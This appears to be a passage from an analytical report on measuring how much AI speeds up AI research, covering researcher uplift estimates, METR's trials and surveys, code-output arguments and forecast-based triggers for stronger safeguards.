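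If experiment compute grew faster than before, it therefore probably explains a noticeable part of the acceleration, perhaps a fifth to a third. Tadepalli doesn't have the data to support the more precise claim that AI's share is below half.

The disagreement may also be partly about what "due to AI" means. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the extra experiments because Anthropic had no use for so many before AI could write the code. That is fair if the question is whether the acceleration would have happened without AI, but wrong if the question is whether it can continue on a fixed number of chips. In Tadepalli's model, a rule that held experiment compute to its old trend would have reduced a threefold acceleration of software progress to 1.8-fold. Tadepalli therefore thinks the argument favours limits on research compute, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed.

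A company should specify which of these questions a trigger is meant to answer. If it wants to know whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without further investment, it should exclude the acceleration that came from extra chips. If it wants to know how soon it will need stronger safeguards, it should include that acceleration for as long as it can keep buying chips.

### Data that would separate the explanations

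Anthropic already has most of the relevant records. The table shows what each explanation predicts, both in those records and for the following year.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers faster | More software progress from the same staff and experiment compute, especially after a better model becomes available inside the company | Further acceleration as models improve, unless research gets harder just as quickly |
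| More experiment compute | Experiment compute growing faster than before October 2025 | A slowdown when the supply of chips stops keeping up |
| A late move to large-scale reinforcement learning | A sharp rise in its share of training compute in late 2025 | A steady faster pace, with no further acceleration |
| One unusually large model | Mythos Preview far above its neighbours in training compute | A return towards the old pace |
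| Faster hiring | Research staff growing faster than in the baseline period | A slowdown once new hires level off |

The most useful single data series would be Anthropic's monthly experiment compute since early 2024. If compute stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's mechanism did not operate and METR's 80% needs no correction for it. If compute grew several times faster, the correction could be as large as Tadepalli says. Even then, we would also need to know how Anthropic set its research budget to tell whether AI caused the growth.

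Anthropic could measure AI's effect more directly with an experiment. It could give comparable research teams the same number of chips and let only some of them use its newest model for a few months. It could also vary the number of chips while every team used the same model. Anthropic could use the two comparisons together to estimate the exponents in the formula, which are currently based on judgement. The teams without the newest model would lose time, which a company racing its competitors might not accept.

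Comparing companies is an easier check. OpenAI's researchers also had strong coding agents, yet OpenAI's pace on the public index rose only from about 10 points a year to 12 between August 2025 and July 2026. If AI assistance alone could double the speed of progress, OpenAI should have sped up more. But OpenAI's use of AI for research coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July, too late to affect most of the models released by then, so scores from late 2026 and early 2027 will be a better test.

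Outsiders are getting some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs and how they allocate their compute, and it gives Anthropic's own first figures. One set of figures can't show a change in trend, so they will help explain an acceleration only if Anthropic keeps publishing them and adds the earlier years. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such measurements. It was less forthcoming during METR's assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

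## Estimating how much AI speeds up researchers today

Researcher uplift can be measured while the research is still going on, before it has produced new models whose scores could reflect the speedup. If AI doubled the productivity of a company's researchers in October, the company could in principle find out that month, perhaps half a year before it finished the first models to benefit. Uplift is also easier to attribute than a rise in scores, which could come from more chips or faster hiring, because it includes only AI's contribution. But uplift is hard to measure because it compares researchers' output with what they would have achieved without AI, and hardly any of them still work without it.

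People also mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research says a company has a fourfold "serial" uplift if it would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold "parallel" uplift is as useful as having four times as many staff, which helps much less because large teams are harder to coordinate. A fourfold uplift can also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The conversions below use the serial meaning.

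### From uplift to overall progress

With experiment compute held fixed, a fourfold uplift makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula (4^0.55, where 0.55 is the exponent for labour). Greenblatt attributes two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to growing training compute, which stays on its old trend. So

overall speed-up = 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

For overall progress to double, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3. In Anthropic's example, software progress has to triple, which requires an uplift of 7.4.

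Cotra made a similar calculation in November 2026, working backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra assumed that software progress was two to three times as fast and that labour and experiment compute mattered equally. The exponent is then 0.5, so the uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9.

Cotra then accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the company doesn't hire any faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months.

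The size of this correction is very uncertain. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 6.25, and the company is now one baseline-year of software progress ahead of its old trend. If that extra year has made research 20% harder, the company needs 1.2 times the research input. That requires 1.44 times the uplift, which brings it to 9, close to Cotra's figure. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort roughly tripled each year while software progress held steady. If one extra year requires three times the input, the uplift must be nine times as high, or about 56. Nobody reports an uplift that high at Anthropic, so either research gets harder much more slowly or something other than labour, such as extra experiment compute, made up the difference.

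Cotra points out that 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report with the company's internal models. The match is weak support because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI changes which tasks people do as well as how fast they do them. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes eight a day instead of four, along with the same four documents.

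The work the engineer used to do in a day would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The work the engineer now does in a day would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The value of the engineer's work normally rises by a factor between these two. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41. The three measures differ far more if AI has a larger effect on one kind of task.

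| Effect of AI on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to half an hour | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| From 5 hours to 1 hour | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |

The relevant measure for a trigger is the increase in value. Surveys and output counts often measure something closer to the uplift on new tasks, which is too high because it includes work that people would not do if AI had not made it easier. METR calls this work "Cadillac tasks".

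An example from Anthropic shows how much the time a person would need to do the AI's work could exceed the time the AI saves. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says such work would not have happened without Claude, so it did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

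### Randomised trials

A trial can measure what people achieve without AI by withholding it at random. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval from 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026). The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved greatly, but the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between the measured and perceived effects is still a good reason to be wary of self-reports.

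METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04 on the tasks in the trial.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

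*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to correct for these losses. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. So the missing data don't necessarily hide a severalfold gain, though this kind of correction relies on guesses about tasks that nobody submitted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this trial design no longer gives reliable results. Developers now run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait, so the time they spend on one task is hard to define. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials that assign some developers, rather than some tasks, to work without AI. Either would get more expensive as AI became more useful, because the people working without it would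 lose more output. A company that wants monthly estimates therefore can't rely on trials alone.

### Staff surveys

A survey costs little and can cover a whole company in a week. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. On one wording, they estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027.

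The spread between 1.4 and 2 suggests that the estimates may be unreliable, because METR had designed two of the three value questions to give about the same answer. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

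The sample may also be biased, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The respondents' answers were broadly consistent with one another, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was much higher, a fourfold increase in output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks if respondents followed the wording. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

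Greenblatt guessed that the same model gave a serial uplift of about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Estimates for one model at one company differed by a factor of 2.6. Part of this disagreement may come from different definitions of uplift. People who code four times as fast but spend half the day on work that AI doesn't help with have a serial uplift well below 4.

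METR found further problems with an earlier Anthropic survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the staff who use the tools.

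A company could also ask the same people the same question every few months. If staff always overstate their uplift by a factor of two, the percentage change from one survey to the next is still correct. But this fails if the bias grows, for example because staff hand more work to AI and forget how long it used to take.

### What eight times as much code implies

Code records don't depend on people's impressions. But Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up. The total amount of code is more informative. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before, and argues that researcher uplift is probably above 2.

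Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code. In the simplest model, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.83.

This result depends little on how easily code is assumed to replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

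| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the simplest model) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimates are so close partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4) and less closely at other values. The assumption that half of the time went into coding matters much more. The simplest model gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa chose half because people he asked found it reasonable, and he agrees that a fuller analysis should vary it.

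Kwa also considers whether the new code is as valuable as the old. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. However, Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times its old level, so longer code can't explain much of the later rise to eightfold.

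Code of little use is harder to correct for. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram every dependency in a project, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Some people may also write more code because coding has become more fun. Even modest corrections lower the estimate substantially. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, the real increase in code is only 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6.

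Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 seems like a reasonable guess, but the code count alone doesn't rule out 1.5. The speedup could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

#### Estimating the hours behind the code

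Researchers can ask an AI model to estimate how long a piece of work would have taken a person, instead of counting lines. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its staff in January 2026. It divided the estimated time without AI by the time the staff actually spent, and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as loose upper limits on uplift. In one small sample, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

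The ratios also leave out the rest of the workday. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, a ratio of 2.5. The gain is smaller when measured on the tasks that filled the day before the speedup. Four hours of coding and four of meetings would now take five hours, a ratio of 1.6.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. It looked for days on which one person's output would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Such days made up 2% of contributor-days in spring 2025 and 8% a year later. The trend suggests a growing speedup from AI, but the spring 2025 figure rests on only 101 contributor-days. The time estimates also varied between the three AI models that made them, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for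 the typical change.

### What the NanoGPT speedrun can show

Public research contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun measure results instead of effort. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Simple and moderately difficult ideas accounted for a factor of about 21. Most of the speed-up came from techniques that contributors took from elsewhere, sometimes with changes.

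That matters for uplift because this is the kind of work AI agents first did well. The contest's history lists four of the records as joint work by an AI agent and a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep and found them similar to recent human ones. One agent did find that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months, but four records are too few to compare agents with people.

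Agents have improved quickly at parts of this work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train a model. They could change little except the optimizer, the method that adjusts the model as it learns. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. By the time of Prime Intellect's later tests, the human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 started at 3,290 steps and reached 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to that record. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

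None of this gives a figure for uplift, because the record includes successes but not the work behind them. According to The Decoder, leading human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions also favour successes, and that the size of an AI contribution is hard to compare with human effort. The contest could be far more useful if contestants logged their hours. For example, if a 1% gain usually took 16 hours, and people with AI needed eight hours for one of the same difficulty, their uplift would be 2.

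Even then, the result might not apply to a leading AI company. The models' training data may have included relevant ideas, and some tricks that help a small model don't help a large one. But developers have used the contest's best-known invention, the Muon optimizer, to train large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

### Faster researchers without faster discovery

Experiments take time even when the code for them is ready. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with researchers about what would happen if intellectual labour became abundant. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

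Suppose a researcher spends two days writing code, one day thinking, and four days waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 7 days to 5.2, and discovery becomes only about 1.35 times as fast. The researcher can use the saved time to start other experiments, but only while chips are available to run them. Anthropic faces a related limit, since its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

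High uplift also does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. If uplift jumps to 4 and stays there, progress speeds up once and then slows again as research gets harder. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much each improvement in AI raises uplift, which is part of the condition for self-sustaining feedback. A trigger therefore needs to track the change in uplift as well as its size.

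The estimate also depends on how much AI was already helping during the baseline period. If uplift was 1.3 then and is 4 now, researchers have become 3.1 times as productive since. Software progress would be 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, rather than the 2.1 times found by comparing with no AI.

AI's effect on research also appears with a delay, so an uplift measured today mostly predicts the pace of the next models. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's scores, the cause would have been earlier models, so the jump was little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because a more capable model should speed up research even more than the weaker ones did.

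### The uplift that would double the rate of progress

Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the uplift needed to double overall progress across that range, assuming that experiment compute stays on its old trend and research does not get harder.

| Labour exponent | If software progress must be 2.5 times as fast | If it must be 3 times as fast |
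|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The best guess is an uplift of 5 to 7 when the doubling begins, and perhaps 10 after it has lasted several months. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower because it is the uplift needed to double only the research part of progress, while Anthropic's threshold covers aggregate capabilities. If the company also expands experiment compute in step with its researchers' productivity, an uplift of 2.5 to 3 is enough to double progress.

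Anthropic's estimate in spring 2026 was far higher. It said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If it was seeing a fourfold uplift, the required uplift would be about 40-fold, which fits only the top right corner of the table. Greenblatt doubted that so much would be needed, and suggested that Anthropic might instead expect its survey to show a 40-fold uplift by the time real progress had doubled.

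The same formula can convert the various uplift estimates into rates of progress.

| Estimate | Uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
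| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic, November 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the model scores. If AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast in autumn 2026, as METR's figures imply, the formula gives an uplift of only about 3.2. The staff may have overstated their gains, or research may have become harder and offset part of them. The newest internal models may also have arrived too recently to affect the scores.

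A company that set a trigger at an uplift of 5 in spring 2026 could therefore have measured anything from 1.55 to 4, depending on whom it asked, and the true threshold could have been anywhere from about 3 to 40. The company could narrow the threshold range by running the same survey every quarter and comparing the results with the pace of progress in later models. After a few model generations, it would know which survey results had corresponded to which rates of progress, even if the survey overstated the true uplift.

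## Triggers that fire on a forecast

A company that uses today's researcher uplift to predict the pace of its next models is already forecasting, and a forecast trigger turns such a forecast into a rule for when to act. The company names a level or rate it must be ready for and estimates how long its preparations will take. It then fits a trend to past measurements, projects a range of arrival dates, and acts once the chance of arrival within the preparation time exceeds a set threshold.

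### Projecting an arrival date

Take the two-month time horizon that the LessWrong post proposed as a red line. Two months of work is about 333 hours. (Counting it as 350 hours would add only a week.) METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and a doubling time of three and a half months is about 105 days. The time left is then

log₂(333 / 16) × 105 = 4.38 × 105 ≈ 460 days

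and the level should arrive in June 2027. The table shows how this result changes with the starting point, the wording of the level and the trend. In the last two columns, the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes less time than the one before.

| Starting point and level | Days, steady doubling | Days, each doubling 10% shorter | Days, each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
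| 16 hours to 333 | 460 | 388 | 327 |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of METR's interval) to 333 | 556 | 449 | 364 |
| 55 hours (top of the interval) to 333 | 273 | 251 | 231 |
| 16 hours to 1,440, if "two months" means calendar time | 680 | 520 | 402 |

If the trend speeds up, every forecast date moves closer, and the most distant dates move the most. The starting level then matters less. The dates forecast from the two ends of METR's interval are 283 days apart with steady doubling and 133 days apart in the last column.

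A newer projection can use the November figures that Faisal repeats: a time horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at the start of September, the remaining 3.1 doublings take 335 days and end in early August 2027, about six weeks later than in the March projection. The two projections agree well given how rough the inputs are. "About a work week" could also mean 30 hours, which would make the date about seven weeks later, or 50 hours, which would make it about five weeks earlier.

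Measurement errors shift the projected date. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considers plausible, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would move the March projection by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time would move it by six or seven weeks. In 2023 and 2024, models also crossed the range from two to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, so a trend fitted through those years could be too steep for later years.

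The forecast also assumes a shape for the trend. METR uses an exponential because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. The exponential fit therefore gives no information about when growth might end.

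### Choosing the chance that sets off the rule

To turn a forecast date into a rule, the company also has to decide how likely arrival must be before it acts. Suppose it needs a year to prepare. If METR's interval is a 95% interval, the typical error in the starting level shifts the arrival date by about 72 days. If the doubling time is uncertain by a fifth, that adds a second error of 92 days. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the typical error in the arrival date is about 117 days. With normally distributed errors, the chance as of March 2026 that the two-month level would arrive within a year was about 21%.

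| Chance of arrival within a year that fires the trigger | Firing date | Time horizon on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2026 | 11 hours |
| 20% | March 2026 | 16 hours |
| 50% | June 2026 | 30 hours |
| 80% | September 2026 | 57 hours |

Choosing a threshold of 10% rather than 80% changes the trigger date by eight months, and the choice should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. If being caught unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing, the company should start preparing when the chance reaches about 10%. A company that has promised to halt may want a higher threshold, but at 50% its preparations will be late half of the time.

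### How a forecast shortens the delay and adjusts the level

A rate trigger can't fire until models show the faster pace. The invented company with a release every two months needed eight months to detect a doubled rate. Suppose its staff surveys show researcher uplift rising from 2 to 4 in half a year, and the company believes that an uplift of 5.3 would double overall progress. If uplift keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 5.3 in about ten weeks. A forecast trigger could fire at the time of the survey, about ten months before the rate trigger. If staff overstate their uplift by a factor of two, the doubling of progress is more than eight months away, and the forecast trigger still fires well before it.

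A forecast also improves on a fixed level because it fires at a lower level when progress is faster. With a year to prepare and a 50% rule, the trigger fires at 30 hours if the time horizon doubles every 105 days. It would fire at about 100 hours if the doubling time were seven months, and at five hours if it were 60 days. With a fixed level, somebody would have to notice that progress had sped up and lower the threshold.

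The company can also allow for several possible dangerous levels instead of choosing one. Suppose it thinks serious danger is equally likely to begin at 80, 333 or 1,400 hours. In March 2026, the chances of reaching those levels within a year were about 92%, 21% and 2%, which average 38%. That average is well above 20%, so a rule with a 20% threshold would have fired, although it would have only just fired if based on the middle level alone.

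### How much depends on the model

These benefits are only as good as the projection. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, shows how few assumptions it takes to produce a date and how much each one matters. The model has eight parameters and two main equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

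S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute, and β (beta) sets how quickly research gets harder. In the second equation, f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how steeply f rises.

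Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The two growth rates multiply to a 13-fold yearly gain in effective compute. In the model, going from 50% automation to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold gain in effective compute, or roughly 7 to 20 months at that pace. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and only β and v change this date much. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

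The events of 2026 do provide a rough test. Labour's exponent in the model is around 0.2. METR's autumn figures for Anthropic imply that AI was making software progress about 1.9 times as fast. To achieve that through labour alone, AI would have had to multiply labour about 20-fold, which in the model means doing 95% of the tasks. Nobody describes Anthropic that way. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or something else, such as extra experiment compute, did part of the work. (Kwa treats AI help like extra staff, which is worth less than making the existing staff faster.)

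Kwa wrote the simple model partly in reaction to the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model. One of those parameters determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A company that based a trigger on that model's forecast could make the trigger fire or not by adjusting a parameter that nobody can measure well.

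A different model leads to much later dates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input that limits new ideas. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute:

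future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halved today, the 460 days in the example would become 920. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. But their model leaves out research labour, whether by people or AI, so it can't show AI research accelerating itself, as they acknowledge. The model would be a poor basis for this kind of trigger, but it does suggest that the straight-line trend may depend on ever larger purchases of chips. Recent progress has been faster than even that trend. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive about seven and a half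 months later, in April 2027.

### What METR's pilot survey found

A company could ask people for probabilities instead of relying on one model. METR tried this in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute, in the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. METR asked eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, for the chance of a threefold acceleration lasting two years. Specifically, effective compute would have to grow in some two-year period before 2029 by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

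| Condition | Specialists, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition moved the superforecasters' estimate close to that of the specialists, who hardly changed theirs. Neither group would have learned much from higher scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. The specialists thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

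A trigger set at a 15% chance would have fired immediately on the specialists' forecast, but on the superforecasters' forecast only after AI had succeeded at the month-long projects. A trigger set at 50% would not have fired on either forecast, even after that success. METR treats the results as suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot's question is also still open, because a pace of 1.9 times the baseline at one company is well short of a threefold acceleration.

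The two groups agreed much less about consequences. Superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, below 0.5%. The specialists' medians were all above 18%, and a gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration. People who agree on when a level will be reached may therefore still disagree about whether reaching it calls for a halt.

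### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Several forecasters became more cautious in 2025, shortly before or during the start of Anthropic's acceleration. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimated chance of full research automation before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Most of the scenarios in which automation still arrived by then required a breakthrough that broke the trend. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. A significant reason was that the group now expected less speed-up from AI before full automation. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had started improving faster about two months before this forecast.

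Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, but METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.6- or 1.7-fold by autumn. The AI Futures Project missed by more, over a shorter period. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now infer a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's report, about the figure obtained by attributing 80% of the extra progress to AI.

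Forecasts of level were also too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies became unable to keep raising the share of their compute spent on reinforcement learning. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. Other researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. Their median forecast passed seven minutes by 2028 and reached 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model scores close to the maximum on the test.

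Forecasts can also be too high. These misses drew attention because progress had just sped up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, an earlier narrative forecast from the same group. But Naam estimates that the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieve on the company's own research at 80% success, so the same forecast was too slow on one measure and far too fast on another.

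A general correction factor would therefore not help much, and there is no long record from which to calculate one. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how reliable its probabilities are. They also find that people who have similar training, work at the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

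### Extrapolations after METR's report

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published several new projections of when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and keep only its AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
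| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Todd extrapolated the same Anthropic data and also got near-full automation by about the end of 2027. Cotra showed that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

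The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their data, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. The February date is also questionable because a 1.7-fold speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it are the ones in which AI improves exceptionally fast. If the model was wrong for another reason, or if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, those simulations may be the wrong ones to keep. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May produced later dates.

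The speed of the revision is a problem for any trigger that uses such forecasts, because a forecast removes the wait for new models only if the forecasters anticipate the acceleration. In August, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, every member expected one in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. If a company needed a year to prepare and used these forecasts to act when the chance of arrival within a year reached 50%, its trigger would probably not have fired in August. If the February date were right, it would have fired about nine months too late, in November.

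Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the conclusion that full automation of research will come sooner from the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating afterward. He now believes the first much more strongly and sees a more moderate case for the second. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running out of compute for experiments, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but compute could still become the limit a little later. A forecast trigger should specify which of these events it projects, because a company could correctly predict the date of automation but still be wrong about what follows.

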